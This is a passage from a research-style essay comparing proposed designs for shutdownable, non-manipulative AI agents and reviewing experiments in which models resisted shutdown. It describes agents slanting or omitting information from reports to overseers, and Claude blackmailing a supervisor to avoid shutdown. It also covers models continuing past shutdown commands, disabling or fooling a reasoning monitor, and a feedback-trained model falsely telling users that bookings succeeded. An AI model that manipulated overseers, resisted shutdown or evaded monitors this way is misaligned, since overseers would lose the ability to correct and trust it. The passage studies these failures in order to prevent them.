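A first attempt at this gives each verdict a fixed weight, whatever its real probability. Arbital gives an example that works like the coin and the arm. An agent gives 75 per cent of the weight to its ordinary goal, assuming that the button is not pressed, and 25 per cent to its shutdown goal, assuming that it is. An asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of striking the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits itself to pressing it if, and only if, the asteroid strikes. If the button is not pressed, the asteroid must have missed, so the agent acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25 per cent.

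The mistake is to treat the verdict as evidence about the rest of the world. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's that is meant to avoid this. An agent might, for example, maximise its reward signal while ignoring any effect of its actions on the program that calculates the reward. It would then have no incentive to rewrite the program. *Causal indifference* applies the idea to a shutdown instruction. Instead of asking what the world is probably like given that the board approves, the agent asks what would happen if something outside the model simply set the verdict to approval. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is do(approve), and it removes every arrow leading into the verdict. In Carey and Everitt's formulation, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

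E[output | do(approve)] + E[shutdown utility | do(suspend)].

Writing the halting code for the presses now scores 99.9 + 0 = 99.9, and leaving it out scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent writes the code. It also refuses the customer's contract, which would add 1 unit in one case and take away 500 in the other. The trick with the steel stops working too. Setting the verdict to approval from outside gives the agent no evidence about whether the steel arrived, so its expected output stays at 50 whatever it tells the directors. Causal indifference thus solves the problems of subagents that ignore the verdict and of managing the news.

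But the weights in the formula are not probabilities. With equal weights, the agent would refuse the contract even if the board suspended the factory only once in a thousand quarters, when signing would gain about half a unit on average. A designer can choose different weights, but fixed weights don't change when there are signs that a suspension is coming. A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* wanted an agent that would notice such signs and limit the damage without trying to influence the button. If a director arrives at the factory asking about severed fingers, a sensible manager starts to wind down delicate work, whereas a causally indifferent agent gives suspension the same weight as before.

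Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, traces other difficulties to the imagined verdict. The agent plans mostly for improbable worlds in which something other than people's wishes sets the button, so it forms strange beliefs about how the button relates to their intentions. It may, for example, plan for people having bombs ready in case the button fails to depress. At the factory, the agent would plan for a quarter in which the directors meant to vote for suspension but an approval came out instead, and it might put a good deal of effort into preparing for what the angry directors did next.

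### Path-specific objectives

Another approach replaces the arbitrary verdict with the one that would have followed from some standard behaviour. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Humans check 1 per cent of the time, and the robot loses a point if they find that it gave out a wristband wrongly. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so its best policy is to give everyone a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore base the reward for drinks on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot then earns nothing for serving a teenager, even one it gave a wristband, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults.

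They point out that this method isn't suitable when people want the event to give them real control over the agent. For example, a board wants the factory to follow its actual vote, not the vote it would have taken in other circumstances.

*Path-specific objectives* use the hypothetical verdict only to compare actions, and let the agent respond to what actually happens afterwards. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) designed them for "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The designer picks a default action and estimates how the delicate part would develop after it. The agent then uses that estimate to score every available action, so it gets no credit for any effect that passes through the delicate part.

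In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short path. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent scores the push as if the person would still be on the path afterwards. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still adapts to changes it has no incentive to cause.

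At the factory, the designer could treat the verdict as delicate and choose the plain report as the default. The agent would then score every report as if it had the plain report's 80 per cent chance of approval. The plain report would be worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and the slanted one 0.8 × 99 = 79.2. Unlike a causally indifferent agent with fixed weights, this agent can use the real chance of suspension. If a director's questions make suspension more likely after a plain report, the agent can give suspension more weight and prepare for it.

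The designer has to estimate what would have happened after a report that the agent didn't send. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't in general reveal such effects over several time steps, though a simulation can. They suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a simpler rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assuming that it doesn't change. Designers also have to decide what to count as delicate. If they count only the verdict, and the directors' good opinion also helps the factory borrow money, the agent can still gain by misleading the directors to get a loan.

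### An indifferent agent that manipulates

Carey and Everitt prove that both utility indifference and causal indifference can produce an agent that shuts down when told to and keeps its overseer vigilant, meaning that the overseer asks for shutdown whenever it is needed. One large assumption of both proofs is that an agent pursuing its ordinary goal, with no interest in the overseer's instruction, happens to leave the overseer vigilant.

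They give an example in which it doesn't. A person is equally likely to want an AI system to shut down or to continue. If the system leaves the person alone, they ask for shutdown exactly when they want it. If it manipulates them, they may fail to ask. The system is utility-indifferent, so it maximises its ordinary reward on the assumption that the person lets it continue. Manipulating the person raises that reward, so the system manipulates them and then does exactly what they tell it. When the person wanted a shutdown but manipulation kept them from asking, their utility is −4. Their expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than the 0 they would get if the system shut down at the start. A causally indifferent system chooses the same policy.

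Manipulation benefited the agent here for a reason unrelated to the verdict. The same can happen at the factory if a misleading report is easier to write than an accurate one. Suppose the agent has a standard template that leaves out the safety section. Using it frees some staff for the production line and adds half a unit of output. It also misleads the directors, raising the chance of approval to 90 per cent. The table shows the value of each option to the agent, counting a suspended factory as 0 before any compensation.

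| What the agent does | No compensation | Utility indifference | Causal indifference | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 80 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Slanted report that uses 1 unit | 89.1 | 99 | 99 | 79.2 |
| Repair and plain report | 90.25 | 95 | 95 | 76 |
| Misleading template that saves 0.5 units | 90.45 | 100.5 | 100.5 | 80.4 |

Under all three designs, the agent uses the template, avoids the slanted report that uses up output, and leaves the guards off.

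But the agent now has much less reason to mislead the board. Without compensation, the template is worth 10.45 units more than a plain report. With utility indifference or causal indifference, it is worth only 0.5 more, and with the path-specific objective only 0.4. A small penalty for leaving out the safety section would therefore change the agent's choice. The agent would also have little reason to look for a cleverer way of misleading the directors, since it gains nothing from their approval. A penalty alone, by contrast, leaves the agent looking for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. Carey and Everitt likewise suggest combining indifference with other measures, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans and using tools that inspect its inner workings to detect lies.

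### Influence without an incentive

The directors who receive the template are as badly informed as if the agent had set out to deceive them. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if it could gain something *through* that variable. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might affect a variable in a particular way even though the agent has no incentive to control it. Such an effect is a side effect, and the test for incentives doesn't rule it out.

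The danger of side effects depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A part of the world is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. A path-specific objective can make an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable.

They tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommendation systems chose articles for the users, who became more interested in the topics they saw, and the most successful systems periodically replaced the least successful. Ordinary training encouraged the systems to make their users' tastes more predictable. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Preferences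 still changed, because a good recommender shows people more of what they already like, which strengthened those preferences in this simulation. Even random recommendations caused some change.

Side effects can also be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues cite *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) for the problem that an agent may consistently influence a variable it has no incentive to control, if that variable is correlated with its utility. For example, the articles that most interest some readers might also radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change anyone's politics would then radicalise those readers by recommending those articles. At the factory, the quickest reports to write may regularly be the ones that leave out hazards.

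On Klenk's account of manipulation as negligence, an agent that sends such reports is manipulating the board. On other definitions it may not be, since it isn't trying to change anyone's mind. Either way, the directors need accurate information. If the board has its own inspectors and can talk to the workers directly, its judgement is fairly stable, because a careless report is only one of the board's sources of information. Making the agent indifferent to the directors' verdict does much less to protect their judgement when its report is all they have.

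## Incomplete preferences, strict priorities and constraints

Utility indifference leaves the agent with a single scale of value and adjusts its utilities so that approval and suspension tie. The tie is fragile, because making either outcome slightly better or worse gives the agent a preference again. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent with *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST) and no common scale for trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown.

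### Three options without a common scale

Suppose that a suspension switches off the factory agent along with the machines, and consider three histories:

- *Short:* the agent makes 100 parts in one quarter and then shuts down.
- *Long:* it makes 150 parts over two quarters.
- *Long-plus:* it makes 200 parts over two quarters.

A POST agent prefers long-plus to long because both last two quarters and long-plus yields more parts. It has no preference between the short history and either of the others. Thornley defines these terms by behaviour. An agent prefers the option it would reliably choose, and lacks a preference between options if it would choose between them at random. The agent therefore chooses at random between short and long, and still does so when the long history improves from 150 parts to 200.

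No utility function can represent this pattern. If the agent were indifferent between the short history and each long one, all three would have the same utility, yet the agent prefers one long history to the other. Its preferences are therefore *incomplete*. In Thornley's ice cream example, you might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Enough raisins in the mint would make you prefer pistachio, but no improvement or worsening would make a POST agent prefer a history of one length to a history of another.

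### Why the agent would not pay to postpone shutdown

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown or allow it would be little use to its overseers. Thornley replies that real agents choose between gambles, not between histories that are certain to happen. Whatever the factory agent reports, the board might approve or suspend, so every report could lead to histories of the same lengths, but with different probabilities. A competent agent would never give any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then raise it.

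Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference among several prizes will give up nothing to change the odds of getting each. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your free flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Postponing shutdown only changes the odds between histories of different lengths, and a POST agent has no preference among those, so it makes no sacrifice to postpone or hasten shutdown. Thornley calls this property Neutrality. A neutral agent picks one option over another if both have the same possible history lengths and the first is at least as good given every length and better given at least one.

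In the earlier example, slanting the report used 1 unit of output and raised the chance of approval from 80 to 90 per cent. If the board suspends the factory, the agent makes nothing whichever report it sent. If the board approves, the plain report yields 100 units and the slanted one 99. The neutral agent therefore reports plainly, whereas an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would slant the report to raise its expected output from 80 to 89.1.

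Often neither option is better at every length. With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger property, Neutrality+, for these cases. The agent maximises

*u*₁(*X*₁) + *u*₂(*X*₂) + …,

where *u*₁(*X*₁) is the expected utility of option *X* given that shutdown comes after one step, and so on. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in the sum. Designers can give some lengths more weight than others through training, but the agent's own actions don't change those weights. It behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it shuts down, even though it may know perfectly well that it can. It still makes long-term investments. Thornley's example is an agent that can add $1 to a user's account now or, if it is still running, $3 at the next step. With a small, fixed chance of shutdown in between, it waits for the $3.

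All this depends on resistance using up resources. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because time and computing power spent on resistance can't go towards the agent's goal. An exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. A neutral agent would likewise use the misleading template, because the template saves output.

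Neutrality also has a loophole involving news, as utility indifference did. Suppose the quarter's steel has an even chance of arriving. Once it has arrived, the neutral agent reports plainly. But before it knows, it could set up a machine that sends the board a slanted report only if the steel comes. A slightly larger share of approvals would then come in good quarters, raising expected output *given approval* from 50 to about 52.4. The agent builds the machine unless doing so uses up that gain. Thornley accepts that neutral agents have such incentives, but expects them to matter little in practice. The agent must be able to bind itself in advance, which takes resources, and it has no reason to use more of them to hide the arrangement from people who might then shut it down.

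### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make an agent settle on the single best action. To get random choice between lengths, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward function called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times over and cannot remember its earlier choices. In round *i*, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

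λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect at the length it chose. Dividing by *m* gives perfect play the same basic reward in short and long games. The power of λ penalises choosing the same length repeatedly. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent that chose the short game in round one earns 0.95 for a perfect short game in round two, but 1.05 for a perfect long one. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then play that length as well as possible.

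In each game, the agent moves around a grid one square at a time and collects coins. The game ends after a fixed number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end. In one grid, the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2, and the button gives it a third move, enough to reach a coin worth 4 instead. An ideal DReST agent presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin within reach. The researchers score neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of game length, −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*). With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose.

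Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents learned to score well on both neutrality and usefulness. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. With two learning algorithms, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. They were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents trained in the ordinary way, perhaps because random play kept them from memorising the training grids.

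The same team fine-tuned two language models on written choices between short and long histories, and tested them on 500 new problems. In each problem, a model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every history length. An ordinary maximiser would do this because it always raised the overall expected score, but a neutral agent would not.

| | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
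|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a longer history | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Probability of influencing shutdown at a loss | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |
| Problems where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

The fine-tuning had covered only choices with certain outcomes, so the drop in the second row, though partial, supports Thornley's argument that POST leads to Neutrality. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. The test closest to manipulation used an earlier, smaller Llama model and told it explicitly that it could influence a human overseer. DReST training cut how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. This is a large effect, but a fully neutral agent would never do this at a loss, so the training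 didn't make that model safe.

### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who sees no point in paying tax because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they haven't paid. This person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, much as a neutral agent ignores the effect of its choices on the length of its history. If the button on the grid brought a million coins within reach, a perfectly trained DReST agent would still press it only half the time, so the lost performance has no upper limit.

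Thornley denies that the agent is making the tax-dodger's mistake. The tax-dodger would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference for a long history over a short one. This answers the objection that the agent reasons badly, but not the objection that it performs worse. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

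One of Thornley's examples shows how large the loss can be outside a grid. An agent that looks after a user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly, with a 1 per cent chance of being shut down next, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance. If it survives, it earns another $100. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft $3. But theft yields a dollar more whether the agent is shut down or survives, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley accepts this as a drawback but replies that the agent will at least let people stop it. They can then retrain it to care about the law as well as the balance, and repeat this for each new fault. That reply is reasonable for small thefts but weaker for harm that people can't undo or don't notice in time.

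Like an agent with utility indifference, a neutral agent won't put the safety guards back on the presses to win approval, so the factory loses something too.

### Manipulation for a larger budget

Suppose the board is meeting only to set the agent's budget and is not considering a suspension. A larger budget would add 40 units of output this quarter. A plain report has a 50 per cent chance of securing it and a slanted one 70 per cent, and slanting uses 1 unit of output. Slanting therefore gives the agent an expected gain of 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7 units, whether it shuts down at the end of the quarter or ten years later. Because the slanted report is better however long the agent runs, Neutrality *requires* the agent to send it.

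The threat of shutdown doesn't deter this kind of manipulation either. Say auditors will probably expose the report at the end of the quarter, and the board will then switch the agent off for good. The agent will already have its 7 units, and like the thief in Thornley's example, it doesn't count an earlier shutdown as a loss. Permanent shutdown was the board's strongest deterrent against an ordinary maximiser. To deter a neutral agent, overseers have to take away something it values however long it runs, such as the extra output. Thornley suggests a penalty of this sort for agents that resist shutdown, in which people could refuse to support or trade with them.

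POST therefore defends against manipulation of the overseer's decision about when the agent stops. An overseer who also controls budgets, permissions or access to data needs some other protection for those decisions.

### Safety utilities ranked above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, covers more ground by giving the agent five separate utilities, in order of priority:

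1. *Deference:* +1 if the agent proposes its action and waits for a human to approve it, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access:* a penalty for any change in the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness:* +1 if every statement the agent makes is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution:* a penalty for actions that change how well a range of other goals could be achieved, which is meant to discourage irreversible steps.
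5. *The task:* ordinary usefulness, which can never exceed a bound *B* in either direction.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, so it is still an expected-utility maximiser. The weights α₁ to α₅ fall from each utility to the next, and must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅,

α₄ > (2*B*/|*c*|)α₅,

where |*c*| sets how heavily an irreversible step counts. With *B* at 1 and |*c*| at 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 will do. A lie then moves truthfulness from +1 to −1 and loses the agent 12 units. The most it could gain in caution and task utility together is 7, so lying to get the task done never pays.

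Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single round of the off-switch game in which each side has private information and the agent can send messages. Given those weights, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, says only true things, avoids irreversible steps, and then does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds however the information is divided and even if the human makes mistakes. By contrast, the assistant that Garber and colleagues studied sometimes did best by bypassing its user. A drawback of Nayebi's result is that the agent asks every time, even when its overseer has nothing useful to add.

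This design would stop the factory agent from slanting its report with a false statement about the guards. It wouldn't stop the true report that never mentions them, which also avoided a simple penalty for false statements. The agent waits for the vote and doesn't touch the switch, so the choice between the reports depends on the task utility, which is 86.2 for the selective report and 80 for the other. Nayebi proves that the human benefits on average, but only if the human is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, which here would require the directors to notice what the report leaves out.

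A real system would have to learn the five utilities from data. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The bound is proportional to the errors:

P(failure) ≤ *C*(ε_control + 4ε_model).

Here ε_control is how far the agent falls short of the best policy, and ε_model is how far its learned utility departs from the true one. With the weights above, *C* is 3.2, and errors of 0.01 each give a bound of 16 per cent. Wider gaps between the weights lower the bound, provided that the errors don't grow with them. The harder requirement is that the learned utility must stay within ε_model of the true one in every possible situation, not just on average, because a maximiser tends to find the situations where the learned utility overestimates the true one most.

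The guarantee becomes very weak over many steps. The theorem for that case requires the safety margins to exceed a quantity that grows as the agent becomes more patient. The inequalities imply that no choice of weights can meet this requirement unless the agent counts each step less than one-eleventh as much as the step before. The factory agent counted each step 0.9 times as much. Even for an agent impatient enough to qualify, the bound grows very quickly with the number of steps. If the agent counts each step 0.05 times as much as the one before, the bound is about 168,000 times larger for five steps than for one, so it is useless as a limit on a probability unless the errors are tiny. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever misbehave, though checking a fixed number of steps is feasible.

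### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, rewrites the task goal itself, whereas Nayebi adds safety goals above it. Hudson's aim is for the agent to accept updates (shutdowns or changes to its goal) that arrive through channels the designer has designated. The procedure has three steps.

1. Give the agent the ability to refuse any such update at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them.
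2. For each action, work out how well the original goal would do if the agent took that action and refused all updates. Call this *Q*.
3. Reward the agent immediately with *Q* for its chosen action, whether or not it actually refuses, and add a small bonus δ if it accepts. Later rewards count for nothing.

The agent reports plainly mainly because of the strange-looking first step. If the factory agent could ignore a suspension without penalty, it would gain nothing by giving up output to influence the board's opinion, so *Q* is 100 for the plain report and 99 for the slanted one. With the bonus, a plain report that accepts the board's decision scores 100 + δ, which beats a plain report with a refusal (100) and a slanted report with acceptance (99 + δ), so the agent reports plainly and stops when told to.

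Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, in the sense that guaranteeing the agent's goal would survive every designated update would never change which actions are best. Until someone requests an update, the agent also achieves its original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own survival. The performance result also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whichever goal the agent has. Blocking an update must also use something up, because the transformation doesn't discourage interference that uses up nothing.

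It shares that weakness and some others with Neutrality. The transformed agent acts as an agent with the original goal would if it could never be stopped. So it uses the misleading template, leaves the guards off, and slants its report to get a bigger budget, since none of these actions depends on avoiding an update. To cover agents that the factory agent might build, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that resist updates, but this requires a known list of the actions that do so.

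Hudson first tested the idea on grids where an agent had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90 per cent of the time. Ordinarily trained agents refused the request in 78 to 86 per cent of runs. When Hudson removed their ability to refuse, 63 to 80 per cent of agents detoured to a button that disabled the requests. With the transformation, agents shut down in 89 to 92 per cent of runs, about as often as the request came. In a second experiment, agents gathered fruit and could receive an update that changed which fruit they picked. Ordinary agents refused about 95 per cent of the updates, while transformed agents accepted 95 to 98 per cent.

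The third experiment involved concealment. Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat.

| | Goal of passing the tests, monitor fixed | Same goal, monitor can be disabled | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
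| Disabled the monitor | not possible | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The middle row is weak evidence, because the prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor *without actually disabling it*, so models that left it on were following instructions. The fall in disguised reasoning is stronger evidence, since a model that reasons as if the monitor were off has no reason to disguise its reasoning. Nearly all of that fall came from one model, Kimi-K2.5, because the others seldom disguised their reasoning anyway. None of the models had been trained on the transformed goal. The models still cheated, as the theory predicts, because the transformation changes only how an agent treats correction.

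Hudson also criticises POST, arguing that a POST agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The transformation has its own risk, because it gives the agent a working way to refuse. If training fails to replace the original goal, the agent has a strong incentive to use it.

### Constraints that mention what people want

Carey and Everitt took a more direct approach in their work on human control. They set conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution, and in *constrained optimisation* the agent looks for the policy that does best at its task among those that meet these conditions.

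This rules out the manipulation that both kinds of indifference allowed in their example. A person who fails to ask for a shutdown they need is not vigilant, so the agent can't choose a policy that leads to this, however well the policy scores. For the same reason, the agent at the factory can't use the misleading template whenever it would hide a danger serious enough to justify a suspension.

The conditions are hard to check. Vigilance depends on whether continuing would be worse *for the overseer*, and deciding that requires the human utility function. Nayebi objects that this makes the approach hard to use in practice. A designer who could write that function down could give it to the agent as its goal, and would need a shutdown button much less. However, the vigilance condition depends only on whether continuing is better or worse than stopping, so a rough estimate might be enough in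 clear cases. In unclear ones, the agent would look for the most productive policy that the estimate allows, which may well be one for which the estimate is wrong. The conditions also do not rule out manipulation over matters other than shutdown, such as budgets.

### Agents that want to be stopped

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2025) proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal. The agent does useful work so that people will switch it off. It does not aim to survive, and it gains nothing from power that outlasts its task.

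Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that such an agent may frighten or deceive people into stopping it early, as the factory agent did when its designers valued a suspension too highly. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the design can overcome this. They also see an advantage in the agent's readiness to stop, because if it became able to reach its own switch, it would shut itself down and so reveal a dangerous ability. In any case, people can end the agent's misbehaviour by shutting it down, which is what it wants. This limits how long the harm lasts but doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate. A fire at the factory does its damage before anyone reaches the switch, and if the board always stops the agent when it behaves alarmingly, alarming behaviour becomes the agent's quickest way to get a shutdown approved.

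### The designs compared

The table includes three designs from earlier: agents that follow predicted approval, utility indifference and path-specific objectives.

| Design | What it assumes | Manipulation it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | The agent can predict how informed overseers would rate a plan beforehand | Plans that the overseers would reject if they understood them | Good plans that the overseers can't understand |
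| Utility indifference | The designer can set the compensation correctly | Sacrifices made to change how often the board approves | Preparation for a suspension, and honest work done to win approval |
| Path-specific objective | A sound estimate of what would have followed a default action | Sacrifices made to influence the verdict | Honest work done to win approval |
| POST and Neutrality | No preference between histories of different lengths, and resistance that uses something up | Sacrifices made to change when shutdown comes, apart from arrangements made before news arrives | Gains from a longer history, and the deterrent effect of shutdown |
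| Ranked safety utilities | Accurate measures of all five utilities and, over many steps, an extremely impatient agent | False statements and interference with the switch | Constant requests for approval |
| Corrigibility transformation | Designated channels for updates, and interference that uses something up | Sacrifices made to avoid updates | A working ability to refuse, and preparation for a suspension |
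| Constrained optimisation | Knowledge of the human utility function | Influence that keeps overseers from asking for a shutdown they need | Any task performance that would break the constraints |
| Shutdown-seeking agent | Useful work is the easiest way for the agent to get itself stopped | Efforts to avoid shutdown | A new incentive to alarm people into stopping the agent |

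## How AI systems behave in experiments

Most of these designs exist only as theorems and small demonstrations. But language models already write reports and do tasks for people who can stop or retrain them, so researchers can look for the incentive to manipulate in systems that nobody has redesigned to remove it.

At the factory, slanting a report pays when the added chance of approval, multiplied by the stake, exceeds the expected cost. If a model behaves like the factory agent, four things should follow:

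1. It tries to influence its overseers' verdict when its task depends on that verdict.
2. It does so more often when more depends on the verdict.
3. It does so less often when the influence uses up more, or is likelier to end in exposure.
4. It leaves the verdict alone when the verdict makes no difference to the task.

An ideal maximiser would switch from never manipulating to always manipulating as soon as the expected gain in utility exceeded the expected loss. That point differs between scenarios, so across many scenarios the theory predicts that manipulation becomes gradually more common as the gain grows relative to the loss. A single case of a model deceiving its manager doesn't test this prediction, because a model that lies out of habit would do the same. An informative experiment changes the gain or the loss and holds everything else fixed.

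### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study by Lynch and colleagues in which AI agents had access to a fictional company's emails. In the case Thorstad describes, Claude 4 inferred from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), agents in the study acted against the company in numerous cases to defend their earlier goal or to avoid replacement. In a more extreme scenario, which Lynch and colleagues called "highly improbable", an executive was stuck in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and the agent often failed to report the emergency.

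The blackmail fits the first prediction, because the supervisor's decision would have ended the agent's work. Other versions of the scenario fit less well, since some models resorted to blackmail when they were threatened only with replacement and their goal did not conflict with the company's. An agent that cares about nothing but its task has a reason to resist a successor only if the successor would do the job worse. Explicit safety warnings in the instructions did not end the blackmail.

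Blackmail is also a form of coercion rather than manipulation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts a response as blackmail only if the agent contacts the person and implies that their private information will be revealed unless they comply. Considering a threat doesn't count, nor does reporting the affair to someone else. Blackmail of this kind doesn't mislead anyone, so Anthropic's study is only indirect evidence about deception.

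### Models that would not stop

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem, and partway through it was told that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

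Clearer instructions made a large difference. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67 per cent when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter prompting, so the results may depend on small details of the set-up.

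In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The team counted even an attempt to hand in the answers early as a failure to comply.

| Instructions and timing | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown comes before the task | 100% |
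| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearest instructions, even after being told that a newer model would replace them once they were shut down.

The last row of the table is a good test of the fourth prediction. Once the task was complete, shutdown could no longer interrupt it, and the resistance vanished. The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. That seems right, but Omohundro's chess robot has no survival drive either, and a model that resists because shutdown would stop it from finishing its problems has the same kind of reason as the robot. The clearer instructions changed what counted as success. For a model that mainly tries to follow instructions, allowing the shutdown became the most important part of the task, so it had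 nothing to gain by resisting.

Thorstad warns against reading much into this work. It covers one kind of task, in which resistance did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the first clarification came from a single model. The work also doesn't test whether models would manipulate human approval, because the models interfered with a mechanism and the experiment included no person whose opinion they could have changed.

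According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, which the team said businesses hardly ever do. If stressing the goal's importance raises the model's stake in achieving it, this finding fits the theory's second prediction. But the model might simply be treating the emphasis as an instruction to pursue the goal by any means.

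A study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz is harder to reconcile with the theory. Its prompts contained no such language, yet some models acted to protect other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, protected a model that it had a history of friendly interactions with. Shutting down another system doesn't obviously threaten a model's own task, so an agent that cared only about its task should have let it happen.

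### Training on user feedback

In an older experiment, models learned to deceive the users who rated them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings over several rounds.

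In one setting, a user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give the model a bad rating when it admitted the failure. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the model learned to encourage them.

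Williams and colleagues then made the second setting more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest marked it down. The model learned to distinguish the two groups using information about their character. It gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and sensible advice to everyone else.

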